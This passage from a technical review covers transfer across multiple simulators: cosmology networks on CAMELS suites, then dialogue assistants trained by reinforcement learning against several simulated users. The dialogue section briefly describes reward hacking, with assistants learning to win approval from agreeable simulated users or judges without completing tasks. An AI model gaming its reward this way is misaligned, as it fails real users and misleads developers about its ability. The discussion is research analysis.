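Jo and colleagues measured how much Z reveals about the suite with the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a classifier gives a random SIMBA map a higher "SIMBA" score than a random IllustrisTNG map. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With plain pooling, the AUC was 0.97, although the network was not trained to identify the suite. With the penalty, it was 0.53. When they repeated the experiment with over a hundred networks, the AUC averaged about 0.84 without the penalty and 0.51 with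 it.

The penalty stops the network from keeping a separate rule for each suite. The network is then in a similar position to the linear model described earlier, which had to average its simulators' rules. The average may still be wrong for a third suite or for the real universe.

### What the penalty gained

Jo and colleagues report that the penalty reduced the error on unseen suites by about 17 percent for Ωm and 38 percent for σ8, compared with the same kind of network trained on the same two suites without the penalty. The figures therefore measure the effect of the penalty, not of pooling. They come from one pair of networks, each chosen because it was the most accurate on test maps from the training suites.

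The table gives the mean relative error in percent, first without the penalty and then with it. For the chosen network on Astrid and EAGLE, the errors with the penalty are calculated from the reductions that Jo and colleagues report. The last two columns are averages over many networks.

| Suite | Ωm, chosen network | σ8, chosen network | Ωm, average | σ8, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IllustrisTNG (training) | 4.3 → 4.5 | 4.2 → 7.4 | – | – |
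| SIMBA (training) | 5.3 → 5.6 | 4.9 → 7.9 | – | – |
| Astrid (unseen) | 14.1 → 10.9 | 20.2 → 10.7 | 15.7 → 14.1 | 14.5 → 12.8 |
| EAGLE (unseen) | 18.3 → 16.3 | 12.9 → 9.2 | 16.9 → 17.9 | 12.7 → 11.8 |

The penalty raised the error for σ8 by about three points on both training suites, so some of the features that identify the suite must also carry information about σ8. The error for Ωm hardly changed.

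On the unseen suites, the average gains are about 2 percent for Ωm and 9 percent for σ8, much smaller than the headline gains, and the average Ωm error on EAGLE rose. The chosen network without the penalty had a σ8 error of 20.2 percent on Astrid, three standard deviations above the average for such networks, so part of the headline gain comes from an unusually poor baseline. Jo and colleagues selected networks using only the training suites, so they did not choose this one for its poor result on Astrid. But their rule evidently does not predict well how a network will do on a new suite.

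σ8 varies only between 0.6 and 1.0, so a network that always predicted 0.8 would have a mean relative error of about 13 percent. Compared with that, the average network learned almost nothing useful about σ8 in Astrid and EAGLE, with or without the penalty. The chosen network with the penalty did somewhat better, at about 9 to 11 percent. For Ωm, always predicting 0.3 would give an error of about 44 percent, so errors of 14 to 18 percent mean the networks did extract real information about it.

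The penalty was much more reliable at reducing bias. Averaged over many networks, the bias in σ8 fell from 0.13 to 0.02 on Astrid and from 0.09 to 0.02 on EAGLE. This matters because averaging over more sky does not reduce bias. However, a network can also have a low average bias by predicting values near the middle of the range.

It is hard to tell what caused the gains because the two versions differed in more than the penalty. The version with the penalty also had the compression term γI, which could help by itself. Jo and colleagues also tuned the versions separately, so Z had 1,375 numbers with the penalty and 793 without it.

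As the penalty weights β and γ increased together, the error on the training suites rose steadily, while the error on the unseen suites fell at first and then rose. The error on the unseen suites reached its minimum at a weaker penalty for Ωm than for σ8. A developer therefore needs data from outside the training suites to choose the penalty's strength, as was also the case for invariant risk minimisation on Colored MNIST. With four suites, a developer could train on two and tune on the third, but would have only one left for testing.

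Jo and colleagues think the instability is inherent in the method. Ideally, the network would find every feature that IllustrisTNG and SIMBA have in common. In practice, each training run finds a different subset, and nothing in training favours the features that Astrid or the real universe also shares.

They also trained networks without the penalty on every pair of suites and checked how well Z revealed which suite a map came from. The AUC was between 0.81 and 0.83 for every pair that included SIMBA and between 0.57 and 0.59 for the other three pairs. SIMBA's maps contain much more diffuse ionised gas, probably because of its strong jets. IllustrisTNG, Astrid and EAGLE are so alike in these maps that pooling two of them would add little variety. Transfer can still be poor between suites with similar maps, because the same map can correspond to different values of Ωm in different codes.

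### One simulator with a wide range of outcomes

In 2023, Natalí de Santi and co-workers obtained good transfer from a single suite, Astrid. They trained a graph neural network, which treats each galaxy as a point, links nearby galaxies, and repeatedly updates each point using information from its neighbours. Given the galaxies' positions and their velocities along one direction, the network estimated Ωm well on four other galaxy-formation models. Networks of the same design did not transfer well when trained on IllustrisTNG or SIMBA.

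The team attributed the difference mainly to how much the number of galaxies varies in Astrid, from about 30 to 5,000 per box. Ni and colleagues traced this variation to two of Astrid's settings. One controls the speed of the winds from exploding stars, which affects star formation more in Astrid than in the other codes. The other controls how strongly black holes heat the gas around them. More heating stops the black holes from growing, so fewer become massive enough to launch jets, and the total feedback falls. This setting also varies over a wider range than its counterparts in the other suites. As a result, Astrid's simulations cover nearly the whole range of small-galaxy populations found in IllustrisTNG and SIMBA.

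This helps because, as in the linear example, the weight on an artefact falls as its relation to the answer varies more in training. The number of galaxies in a box acts partly as an artefact, since it depends on the feedback recipe as well as Ωm. If boxes with the same Ωm can contain very different numbers of galaxies, a network learns to rely less on the count and more on how the galaxies are arranged and how fast they move. That variation can come from several simulators or from one simulator with sufficiently varied outcomes.

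de Santi, Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues (2025), in *Galaxy Phase-Space and Field-Level Cosmology*, took this idea further with L-Galaxies, a *semi-analytic* model. Such a model simulates only the dark matter and then uses formulas to place galaxies in the haloes, which makes it far cheaper than simulating gas. They varied 14 settings over enormous ranges. One star-formation setting spans 19 orders of magnitude, so many of the simulated universes cannot resemble ours. The catalogues contained between 1 and 19,308 galaxies, a wider range than in any other suite they tested. Tobin and colleagues used unrealistic random textures for the same purpose in robot vision.

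One study trained a network on 850 simulations, making ten galaxy catalogues from each with a randomly chosen minimum galaxy mass. The network's mean relative error for Ωm was 8.6 percent on new L-Galaxies catalogues. With no outliers removed, the error stayed below 12 percent on three other semi-analytic models (GAEA, SC-SAM and SHARK) and on four suites that simulate gas (Astrid, SIMBA, IllustrisTNG and EAGLE).

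The four semi-analytic models are not fully independent, because they all run on the dark-matter simulations that accompany Astrid. The GAEA and SHARK tests may therefore have reused some of the dark-matter universes in the network's training data. This overlap is unlikely to explain much of the transfer, because the network did equally well on SIMBA and IllustrisTNG.

The network did less well in two harder tests, with an error of 14 percent on a version of IllustrisTNG with 28 varying settings and 28 percent on Magneticum. The earlier network trained on Astrid had stayed below 13 percent on both. Magneticum's catalogues contain 3,655 galaxies on average, well within the range of L-Galaxies. A wide range of galaxy counts is therefore not enough to ensure accuracy on Magneticum, and some other difference between it and L-Galaxies must contribute to the error.

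A network trained on GAEA was significantly less robust, which de Santi and colleagues attribute to GAEA's narrower range of galaxy counts. This result fits the pattern of IllustrisTNG and SIMBA in the 2023 study. But a developer could not easily have predicted that Astrid and L-Galaxies would work and the others would not. Pooling all the available suites would protect against choosing the wrong one.

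### Varying many settings is not enough

A natural way to widen the range of outcomes from a single simulator is to vary more of its settings. Ni and colleagues varied 28 settings in IllustrisTNG instead of 6. The range grew for many quantities, but only modestly for the clumpiness of gas. They suggest that the effects of many settings tend to cancel one another. The extra variation also made σ8 harder to estimate from maps of all matter. The error on held-out simulations from the same suite rose from 2.4 to 6.0 percent, while the error for Ωm stayed at about 3 percent.

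In a stricter test, Nagamine and colleagues took a graph network that another team had trained on 1,024 IllustrisTNG simulations with 35 varying settings, and applied it without retraining to 201 simulations from CAMELS-CROCODILE. This new suite uses a different feedback recipe. Its team calibrated the winds from exploding stars against detailed simulations of gas bubbles instead of the properties of whole galaxies.

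The network did no better than always predicting the average true value of each parameter. Its typical error for Ωm rose from 0.035 on IllustrisTNG to 0.132, and for σ8 from 0.093 to 0.124. In several universes where Ωm was between 0.35 and 0.5, its estimates were between 0.07 and 0.12, and one estimate was below zero.

Most of the Ωm failures came from 46 simulations that contained more galaxies than any in the training set. On the other 155, the Ωm error was 0.053, about 1.5 times the error on IllustrisTNG. This agrees with the explanation of the Astrid and L-Galaxies results, because training on higher galaxy counts might have avoided most of the failures. Restricting the test to galaxy counts covered in training helped much less for σ8.

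The network also greatly underestimated its uncertainty. Nagamine and colleagues divided each error by the network's predicted uncertainty, squared the result and averaged it over the test cases. Accurate uncertainties would give an average of about 1, but the averages were 30 for Ωm and 25 for σ8, even excluding the three worst cases for each parameter. For σ8, the average was still 22 in the simulations with familiar galaxy counts. An astronomer who applied such a network to real observations could get a precise but wrong answer, with no sign of a problem in the output.

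In one test, Nagamine and colleagues changed only a purely numerical setting in the CROCODILE code, the number of star particles that each gas particle can produce. Raising it from 1 to 4 increased the number of galaxies from about 5,100 to 9,200, and the network's estimate of σ8 rose from 0.74 to 0.89 although the true value had not changed. They suggest that the resulting lighter star particles release supernova energy in smaller packets, which have less effect on the surrounding gas.

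They tested only one network and one kind of input. They plan to train a network on CROCODILE and IllustrisTNG together to see whether combining codes restores robustness where varying 35 settings of one code did not.

### Galaxy positions or gas maps

The models that succeeded with a single suite used galaxy positions and velocities, while Ni and colleagues' temperature maps and Jo and colleagues' hydrogen maps describe gas. This could explain why only the models using gas maps needed several codes. Gravity largely determines where galaxies are and how they move, and the codes agree about gravity. They disagree most about feedback, which acts directly on gas.

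Some of the evidence supports this explanation. The network trained on IllustrisTNG matter maps recovered Ωm in all three suites that Ni and colleagues compared, but networks trained on temperature maps from one suite performed badly on the others. The L-Galaxies network had errors below 12 percent for Ωm on both Astrid and EAGLE, whereas MIEST with its penalty averaged 14.1 and 17.9 percent. This comparison is not quite fair to MIEST, because each hydrogen map covers only a fifth of the box, while the L-Galaxies graph network receives the whole box.

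But the input cannot be the whole explanation, because graph networks trained on IllustrisTNG, SIMBA or GAEA used the same galaxy data and still transferred badly. De Santi and colleagues also cite a study that adapted a graph network from SIMBA to IllustrisTNG by matching its internal representations of the two suites, which improved the results but left some bias. Galaxy data also depend on each code's recipes, since feedback determines which haloes contain a galaxy bright enough to count. *Scaling and Cross-Simulation Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for Cosmic-Web Classification* (2026) similarly notes that the numbers and positions of galaxies differ between codes.

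Transfer between simulators can be unreliable even when they model only gravity. De Santi and colleagues describe work by Bayer and co-workers in which data from one gravity-only simulation were out of distribution for networks trained on another, because the simulations differed in resolution and the networks were sensitive to small-scale fluctuations.

Restricting the input also reduces precision. The L-Galaxies network estimates Ωm to about 9 percent within its own suite and does not estimate σ8. On hydrogen maps, the plain pooled network of Jo and colleagues reached 4 to 5 percent for both parameters on its training suites. On matter maps, the IllustrisTNG network reached 3.4 percent for Ωm and 2.4 percent for σ8 in its own suite, but telescopes cannot produce matter maps directly because dark matter cannot be photographed.

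The evidence so far suggests that both the type of input and the variety of the training data matter. Separating their effects would require training networks on Astrid alone and on an equally large pool of several suites, for both galaxy positions and gas maps, and testing all four on the same unseen codes.

### Treating the codes as points in a continuous space

Pooled training and the invariance penalty both treat the suites as a discrete set of alternatives. *Continuous Representations of Baryonic Feedback for Robust Inference from Multiple Simulation Suites* (2025) instead proposes learning a shared, continuous representation of the feedback physics from several CAMELS suites. Each code occupies part of the representation space, and the points in between correspond to intermediate recipes. The paper demonstrates the method on maps of stellar mass and of gas density, temperature and pressure.

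This resembles PaletteSim, which blends the contact responses of several physics engines. Astronomers can average over the continuous space so that their uncertainty about Ωm includes their uncertainty about feedback. They can also estimate from observations which part of the space best matches the real universe. An invariance penalty would hinder this second use, which needs the information about the recipe that MIEST discards.

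The main weakness is that a space learned from a few codes describes only how those codes differ. If real galaxy formation lies outside that range, or if all the codes share an error, averaging over the space will underestimate the uncertainty. A broader set of codes would reduce the first problem. Nagamine and colleagues' suite could help, since its standard version forms stars up to 2.5 times as efficiently as IllustrisTNG in haloes that hold groups of galaxies.

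### A test on the real sky

Nearly all of these tests compare one simulation with another, but a proof-of-concept study by Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) applied a network to real galaxies from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey. They trained it on mock surveys from L-PICOLA, a fast approximate code, and added some from Gadget, a more accurate one. An extra training objective made the network's representations of the two sources more similar. The mock surveys reproduced observational effects, which the CAMELS boxes leave out.

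The average of 25 networks gave Ωm = 0.339 ± 0.056 and σ8 = 0.801 ± 0.061, both consistent with the values from the cosmic microwave background. Lee and colleagues report better predictions than those of networks trained without the extra objective. But Jo and colleagues point out that the method relied on simulations calibrated to the same survey, so the simulations were not entirely independent of the result.

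Agreement with a known value is also a weak test when the uncertainty is this large. The single network that adapted best to the Gadget mocks gave a much tighter estimate, Ωm = 0.282 ± 0.014, about two of its own standard deviations below the microwave-background value.

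## Dialogue: training assistants against several simulated users

A dialogue assistant can learn by trial and error much as a robot does, but by interacting with a user instead of the physical world. Customer-service agents and writing assistants need to practise conversations that depend on the user's replies. Paying people to hold hundreds of thousands of practice conversations would be slow and expensive, so developers have a second program play the user. That program is now usually a large language model instructed to act as, say, a customer who wants to exchange a pair of shoes.

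Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, use a typical set-up. The simulated user receives a goal, such as getting a text shortened, which the assistant is not given. The user and assistant exchange messages for up to five turns each. Two language-model judges, which are given the goal, score the whole conversation from 0 to 10. The assistant learns from these scores by reinforcement learning.

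A simulated user determines what happens after each of the assistant's actions, as a physics engine does for a robot. Its artefacts are habits that real users lack, such as endless patience or phrasing every request in the same way. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that if a simulated user agrees with the assistant's mistakes, the assistant may learn to win approval without completing the task. *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction*, a blog post on the researcher Nicholas Tomlin's website, argues that if some odd wording forces the simulated user to cooperate, reinforcement learning on a large enough scale will find it, even if people would not react that way.

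### How simulated users differ from people

τ-bench is a test of customer service for an airline and an online shop. Each task gives the user a goal and some constraints. The agent is a language model that can look up and change records in a database, and it has to meet the request without breaking the company's rules. An automatic check gives a reward of 1 if the final database matches the expected one and 0 otherwise.

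Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 language models play the same customers in 165 of these tasks. The agent was GPT-5.2 in every conversation. It succeeded in 63.6 percent of the conversations with people, and more often with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8 percent. The table shows how often four features appeared in the users' messages, in percent.

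| Feature of the message | People | GPT-4o as the user |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0 | 1.0 |
| Polite | 15.3 | 49.0 |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3 | 14.6 |
| Changes approach | 8.4 | 19.1 |

The simulated users also tended to give every detail at once. A person might open by asking for help with a return, while a model would supply a name, an email address, an order number and a date. The models rarely blamed the agent when a conversation went badly. These habits make the agent's work easier. The measurements are approximate because they rely on word lists and text patterns, and they cover all messages, not only those that followed an error by the agent.

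Zhou and colleagues score how well models imitate human users on an index from 0 to 100, which combines six measures of behaviour, outcomes and ratings. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. A model's general ability did not reliably predict its score.

The simulators matched people more closely in the agent's success rates than in their conversations. Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty and measured how far the agent's success rate with a simulator differed from its rate with people in each group. The average difference was 9.6 points for GPT-4o, compared with 8.1 points between different groups of people. A simulator can therefore sound quite unlike a customer and still give a fair estimate of how often an agent succeeds. But this agent had not trained against GPT-4o. An agent that had practised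 with it for thousands of conversations might have learned to exploit its politeness.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's retail tasks and found that its success rate varied by nearly 9 points depending on which model played the user. The largest gap was between two models from the same series, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three of the models, the success rate was between 67 and 71 percent.

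Seshadri and colleagues also recruited users in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Compared with these people, simulated users made hard tasks look harder and moderately difficult tasks look easier. The agent consistently served speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) worse than speakers of Standard American English, and the simulators were the poorest substitutes for speakers of AAVE and Indian English. A simulator can therefore match some groups of real users better than others.

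### Whether the errors cancel

Pooling several simulated users should help to the extent that their errors differ. Models from different companies differ in how talkative or hesitant they are, but many of their errors are biased in the same direction. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reviews evidence that models trained to follow instructions all drift towards the same assistant-like language, even when their instructions describe a particular person. A mixture of such models would keep this bias. The paper recommends simulating users with base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants.

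Some simulated users overstate an agent's success rate with humans, and others understate it. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) measured a GPT-5.5 agent on τ-bench, where it succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with human users. Its success rate was between 82.4 and 84.4 percent with three leading commercial models as the user, and 14.9 and 16.0 points below the human figure with two small Qwen3.5 models. An equal mixture of a commercial model and a small one would therefore give between 65 and 67 percent, close to the human rate.

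That agreement would be misleading. Zhou and colleagues found that four models built to imitate people or users also lowered the agent's success, and attributed this to the models' poor grasp of complicated role-playing instructions. A user who forgets what to ask for makes a task harder in a different way from an impatient one. An agent trained on the mixture would meet over-helpful and confused customers but get little practice with ordinary people.

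The commercial models may also be closer to people than those figures suggest. The human rate Phan and colleagues give for GPT-5.5 is the same as the one Zhou and colleagues measured for GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, part of the gap comes from GPT-5.5 being a stronger agent.

The reward can also be biased, and training against several simulated users does not remove that bias, because the agent learns to pass the same automatic check whoever plays the customer. People in the study by Zhou and colleagues judged 70.6 percent of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successful, and 33 percent of those with a reward of 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The check's results were therefore almost unrelated to the customers' judgments. Neither is clearly the right standard, since a customer cannot see whether the agent changed the correct record.

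### Early mixtures

*One Cannot Stand for Everyone!* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduces MUST (Multiple User SimulaTors), a method for training task-oriented dialogue systems, which help people with tasks such as booking a hotel. MUST uses several user simulators because a system trained with only one may work well only with that simulator. The work uses MultiWOZ, a standard collection of task-oriented conversations.

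Liu and colleagues mainly asked which simulator the system should practise with next. Giving each simulator equal time wastes effort on those the system already handles well, but if it neglects one for long, it forgets how to deal with it, as robot controllers did after training in one physics engine and then another. They treated the choice as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler who must divide plays between the slot machines that have paid best and those not tried enough to judge. MUST's rule adapts the choice to how well the system is currently doing with each simulator, while spreading some practice evenly so that the system doesn't forget any of them.

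Systems trained with MUST did better than systems trained with a single simulator in automatic tests and human ratings. They also did better with simulators that neither group had trained with. The human ratings make this evidence stronger than that from most of the robot experiments. The bandit rule resembles the proposal by Dwork and colleagues to minimise the error on the worst training domain, and it is no better at removing a bias that all the simulators share.

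A year later, *Strength Lies in Differences!* (2024) used language models for conversations between two sides with different interests, such as haggling over a price or persuading someone to do something. One version of the system trained with a single fixed simulator that had no particular personality, and others trained with a population of simulated users with different personas, drawn from 20 categories. The varied population led to better results, though training was less stable at first.

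Giving a language model different personas in its instructions is closer to parameter randomisation than to pooling, because the underlying model stays the same. The result is therefore a useful baseline, showing that a single simulator can provide some of the benefit of a mixture.

### Simulator collapse

Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough*, attribute the failure of single-simulator training to what they call simulator collapse. Instruction-trained language models tend to repeat their most typical response, which is known as mode collapse. An assistant that practises with such a model learns a narrow strategy that exploits this response and works badly with other simulators and with people. The paper also gives a theoretical account of simulator collapse.

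A small calculation shows how exploitation can follow from nothing more than maximising the average score. Suppose users are either agreeable or sceptical, and that a fraction q of the simulated ones are agreeable. The assistant can push for an immediate answer, which succeeds with 95 percent of agreeable users and 10 percent of sceptical ones, or it can ask questions first, which succeeds with 70 percent of both. The average success of pushing is

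0.95q + 0.10(1 − q) = 0.10 + 0.85q.

Asking questions succeeds with 70 percent of users. Pushing succeeds more often than that when q, the share of agreeable users, is above about 0.71. If the simulator is agreeable 90 percent of the time, pushing succeeds in 86.5 percent of simulated conversations, so training will favour it. If only half of real users are agreeable, pushing succeeds with 52.5 percent of them. Training would then raise the assistant's score in simulation while making it less successful with real users.

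With the same numbers, sampling more widely from one simulator helps if it brings q below 0.71, and adding simulators helps if it brings the average q below 0.71. Two simulators with q = 0.9 and one with q = 0.2 have an average of 0.67, so an assistant that treats all three alike will ask questions. If all three have q = 0.9, the assistant will keep pushing, even if the simulators word their agreement very differently.

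An assistant with a good memory of the conversation may treat the simulators differently. If it can tell from the user's style which simulator it faces, it can push with the first two and ask questions with the third, as the p(k|x) formula predicts. Its behaviour with a person then depends on which simulator that person sounds like. Some of this adaptation is desirable, since a good assistant treats an impatient user differently from a patient one. It goes wrong when the assistant reacts to a phrase that a simulator overuses and that has nothing to do with patience.

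*LOGIGEN* (2026), a study of automatically generated training tasks, shows the training score diverging from real ability. Its agents trained with a simulated user based on DeepSeek-V3.2, with the temperature (which controls how often a language model chooses less likely words) set to either 0.1 or 1.0. The simulator gave nearly the same reply each time at 0.1 and more varied replies at 1.0.

The agent trained with the low-temperature user earned the higher reward during training. But when GPT-4.1 played the user, that agent's performance rose and then fell as training went on, while the agent trained with the more varied user held steady or improved and eventually overtook it. Choosing by training reward alone would have selected the agent that did worse with GPT-4.1. Because the test user was also a language model, the result shows better transfer between simulators, but not how the agents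 would have performed with people.

Yu and colleagues propose two remedies. The first, Verbalized Sampling, has the simulator write out a distribution of possible responses, including less typical ones, from which its next message is drawn. It needs no additional training. The second, co-training, replaces the single fixed simulator with a population of simulators that keep learning alongside the assistant. A strategy that depends on one simulator's habits then receives less reward, because the others do not share those habits.

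They tested both remedies on Persuasion for Good, in which one side tries to persuade the other to donate to charity; τ²-bench, a successor of τ-bench in which users can also act on the shared environment; and CooperBench, which tests cooperation between agents. Compared with reinforcement learning against one simulator, Verbalized Sampling raised success with held-out simulators by up to 9 percent, and co-training by up to 14 percent. A study with real users showed a similar gain. Both remedies also kept the assistant's strategies varied, whereas training with one simulator narrowed them.

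These are the largest gains, so the typical improvement may be smaller. The baseline is a single simulator that has collapsed, which is easier to beat than one that behaves like people. Wider sampling alone could also achieve most of the best improvement, consistent with the result in *LOGIGEN*. Developers who can use only one simulator should therefore make its replies more varied first.

Co-training's extra gain is harder to interpret because its simulators, unlike those in pooled training, change during training. Some of the benefit may come from facing simulators that adapt, and some from having several of them. Simulators that keep learning could also move away from human behaviour unless training rewards them for staying close to it, but the similar gain with real users suggests that they did not move far enough to do damage.

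Small differences between simulators are hard to trust without repeated runs. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained a small agent on τ²-bench's retail tasks with each of two user simulators, the 20- and 120-billion-parameter versions of the open model gpt-oss. After four passes through the training data, each agent did better with the simulator it had trained with, by 3.9 points for the smaller simulator and 8.8 for the larger. After eight passes the pattern was gone. Results varied between rounds of testing with a standard deviation of 2.9 to 9.5 points, and the study trained each agent only once, so it does not conclude that either simulator is better to train with. With this much variation, a 9 percent gain from one run of such an experiment would mean little.

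### One simulator learned from human conversations

Developers can make one simulator more accurate by training it on what real people write, instead of pooling several. Suh and colleagues tested this by training assistants that differed only in the simulated user they trained with.

All four simulators started from the same language model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters. Three role-played from instructions. The first received only a description of the task and the user's goal. The second began each conversation with a message that a real user had written. The third received a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user who wants quick answers. The fourth, the learned simulator, was trained on the users' side of WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The assistants all started from a smaller Qwen2.5 model and were trained with the same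 judges and algorithm.

The table gives the judges' average score, out of 100, for an untrained assistant and for assistants trained with three of the simulators. The second learned simulator comes from a later WildChat collection with different assistants, and none of the assistants in the table trained with it.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with plain role-player | Trained with personas | Trained with learned simulator |
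|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-player with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Learned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second learned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the learned simulator scored highest in every row, even with role-players it had not trained with. Transfer in the other direction was much worse, and the assistant trained with the plain role-player scored 9.8 points lower with the second learned simulator. The gap between assistants also widened as conversations grew longer, because the learned simulator's later messages were harder to handle than a role-player's tidy follow-up questions.

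Transfer in only one direction makes sense if the learned simulator covers a wider range of behaviour than the role-player. People in WildChat are sometimes cooperative and clear, and sometimes vague or secretive about what they want. An assistant that can handle all of them can also handle a role-player who is always cooperative. The cosmology networks trained on Astrid or L-Galaxies transferred well for a similar reason. In a sense the learned simulator is itself a mixture, since it learned from many different real users.

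In the user study, 283 people wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with the help of two anonymous assistants, and chose the better reply at each of at least five turns. They preferred the assistant trained against the learned simulator to the untrained one in 58.1 percent of choices, and to the one trained against the plain role-player in 57.3 percent. They preferred the assistant trained against the plain role-player to the untrained one in 50.6 percent, no better than chance.

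Training with the plain role-player raised the assistant's score by 20 points with that role-player and by 12 points with the second learned simulator, which was held out from training, but people noticed no improvement. The judges that scored these tests had also supplied the training reward, so the assistant had probably adapted to the judges as well as to the simulated user. When Suh and colleagues used different judges on WildBench, a set of tasks from real conversations, the same assistant beat the untrained one only 55.4 percent of the time. A test with a held-out simulator can therefore overstate an assistant's improvement if the same judges supplied the training reward.

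Replacing the role-player's model with a stronger 32-billion-parameter one brought no significant gain. But a learned simulator of that size produced a better assistant than the 14-billion-parameter version did, and the better assistant won 56.8 percent of comparisons. A stronger role-player writes more fluently, which does not make it more like a person, whereas a stronger learned simulator imitates its human examples more closely. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that general ability does not guarantee a faithful simulated user.

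Suh and colleagues trained only one assistant per simulator from each starting model, so their confidence intervals reflect the choice of test conversations but not variation between training runs. WildBench and both learned simulators draw on WildChat, so the benchmark favours assistants trained with those simulators. The user study avoids this problem but covers only writing. On WildBench, the learned simulator's advantage was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 points on a checklist of requirements, and was not significant in mathematics or programming, where the answer depends less on the conversation.

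A simulator trained on human conversations does not necessarily play a customer well either. UserLM, which was trained on WildChat in much the same way, scored 62.0 on the index of Zhou and colleagues, below most of the ordinary models they list. It put nearly twice as many order numbers and similar codes in each message as people did, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. People chatting with ChatGPT do not have to follow a detailed assignment, so a model can copy their style and still fail at a role that requires it to follow one.

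### A simulator built for training agents

MIMESIS is an attempt to combine human style with the ability to play a role. Phan and colleagues trained versions with 4 and 9 billion parameters in three stages:

- The model learned to predict users' messages in real conversations.
- It then learned to write down a private thought before each message, from a dataset in which users had reported why they wrote what they did and how they felt about the reply.
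- Finally it practised on many simulation tasks by reinforcement learning. One of these rewarded it for showing 13 habits found in real conversations, such as keeping a requirement secret, changing the goal little by little, or refusing to answer a clarifying question.

The 9-billion-parameter version beat leading commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, on four tests of how well a model imitates users. The purpose-built simulators in the comparison also gave success rates on τ-bench within 10.3 points of the human figure, while every off-the-shelf model was at least 14.9 points away.

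Phan and colleagues then froze the simulator and used it to train agents in eight environments. For comparison, they trained other agents with GPT-5.5 playing the user. They tested both groups with nine user models not used in training, and the agents trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine. A further training method, which turned the simulator's private thoughts into advice for the agent, improved the results again with all nine. The agents did not see these thoughts during testing.

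Winning all nine comparisons would be very unlikely if the two kinds of training were equally good and the tests were independent, but the tests are probably not independent. The test users are language models with much in common, so an advantage with one is likely to recur with others. The result does rule out the possibility that the agents had merely adapted to MIMESIS.

GPT-5.5 is a powerful model but a weak baseline here, since commercial models are among the most cooperative simulated users. A mixture of several models would have been harder to beat. MIMESIS also has built-in variety from its 13 habits, so its advantage could come from resembling people or simply from exposing agents to more kinds of difficulty. The comparison with GPT-5.5 does not separate these two explanations.

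### A mixture against one faithful simulator

No study appears to have directly compared a population of simulators with one learned simulator. Yu and colleagues show that a population beats one collapsed simulator, and Suh and colleagues and Phan and colleagues show that one learned simulator beats one role-player. All three studies use a kind of simulator widely considered poor as their baseline.

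The persona condition of Suh and colleagues comes closest to testing variety against fidelity. With the second learned simulator as the user, personas closed 3.8 points of the 9.8-point gap between the plain role-player and the learned simulator. On WildBench's checklists they closed about half of the gap. Varied instructions helped, but the assistant trained with the learned simulator still won 58.5 percent of the direct comparisons on WildBench. Personas do not change the underlying language model, so a population of separately built simulators might have closed more of the gap. People did not rate the persona-trained assistant.

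The linear example gives reasons to expect either result. If a simulator has no artefact, adding others that do can only make the model worse. But a learned simulator is faithful only to the people and period in its data. WildChat's users were talking to models from 2023 and 2024, and Suh and colleagues warn that a simulator has to remain realistic as the assistant's behaviour changes during training. An assistant that has learned to ask many questions will lead the simulator into conversations for which it has few human examples, and its errors there are also artefacts. Several learned simulators, each trained on a different collection of conversations, could limit the effect of these errors. Suh and colleagues had two such simulators but trained on only one, keeping the other for testing.

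A direct comparison would require training the same assistant with a learned simulator, a population of role-players and a population of learned simulators, using the same number of conversations and several random seeds, and then testing the resulting assistants with people. Zhou and colleagues argue that agreement between several simulators makes a result more credible but cannot replace a check with real users.

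Such checks are hard to arrange for customer-service tasks. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) points out that τ²-bench tasks specify the user's behaviour in detail, including changes of mind halfway through, and that people can reproduce it only by following an artificial script. It instead has a language model follow the conversation and show participants cards with new facts and wishes as they become relevant. Participants can then use their own words, although the wishes still come from the experimenter. To limit the cost, Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators and having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain.

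## Particle physics: combining several biased event generators

Unlike developers of dialogue assistants, particle physicists have plenty of real test data. Experiments at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) have recorded hundreds of petabytes of proton collisions. These data have no labels, because no instrument shows whether a given collision produced a pair of Higgs bosons or only ordinary quarks. Physicists therefore train classifiers on simulated collisions, whose labels they know, and apply the classifiers to real ones.

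### Event generators and why they disagree

An event generator is a program that simulates a collision up to the particles that reach the detector. *The Monte Carlo Ecosystem in High-Energy Physics* (van Beekveld, Bothmann and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into stages. The first is the hard scattering, a collision between one constituent of each proton, which the generator computes from quantum field theory. Such calculations are practical for fewer than ten outgoing quarks and gluons, but a realistic event needs hundreds, so the generator adds the rest with a parton shower, a random sequence in which quarks and gluons split into more of them. Quarks and gluons cannot exist in isolation, so the final stage, hadronisation, turns them into particles such as pions and protons. An energetic quark or gluon ends up as a jet, a narrow spray of these particles.

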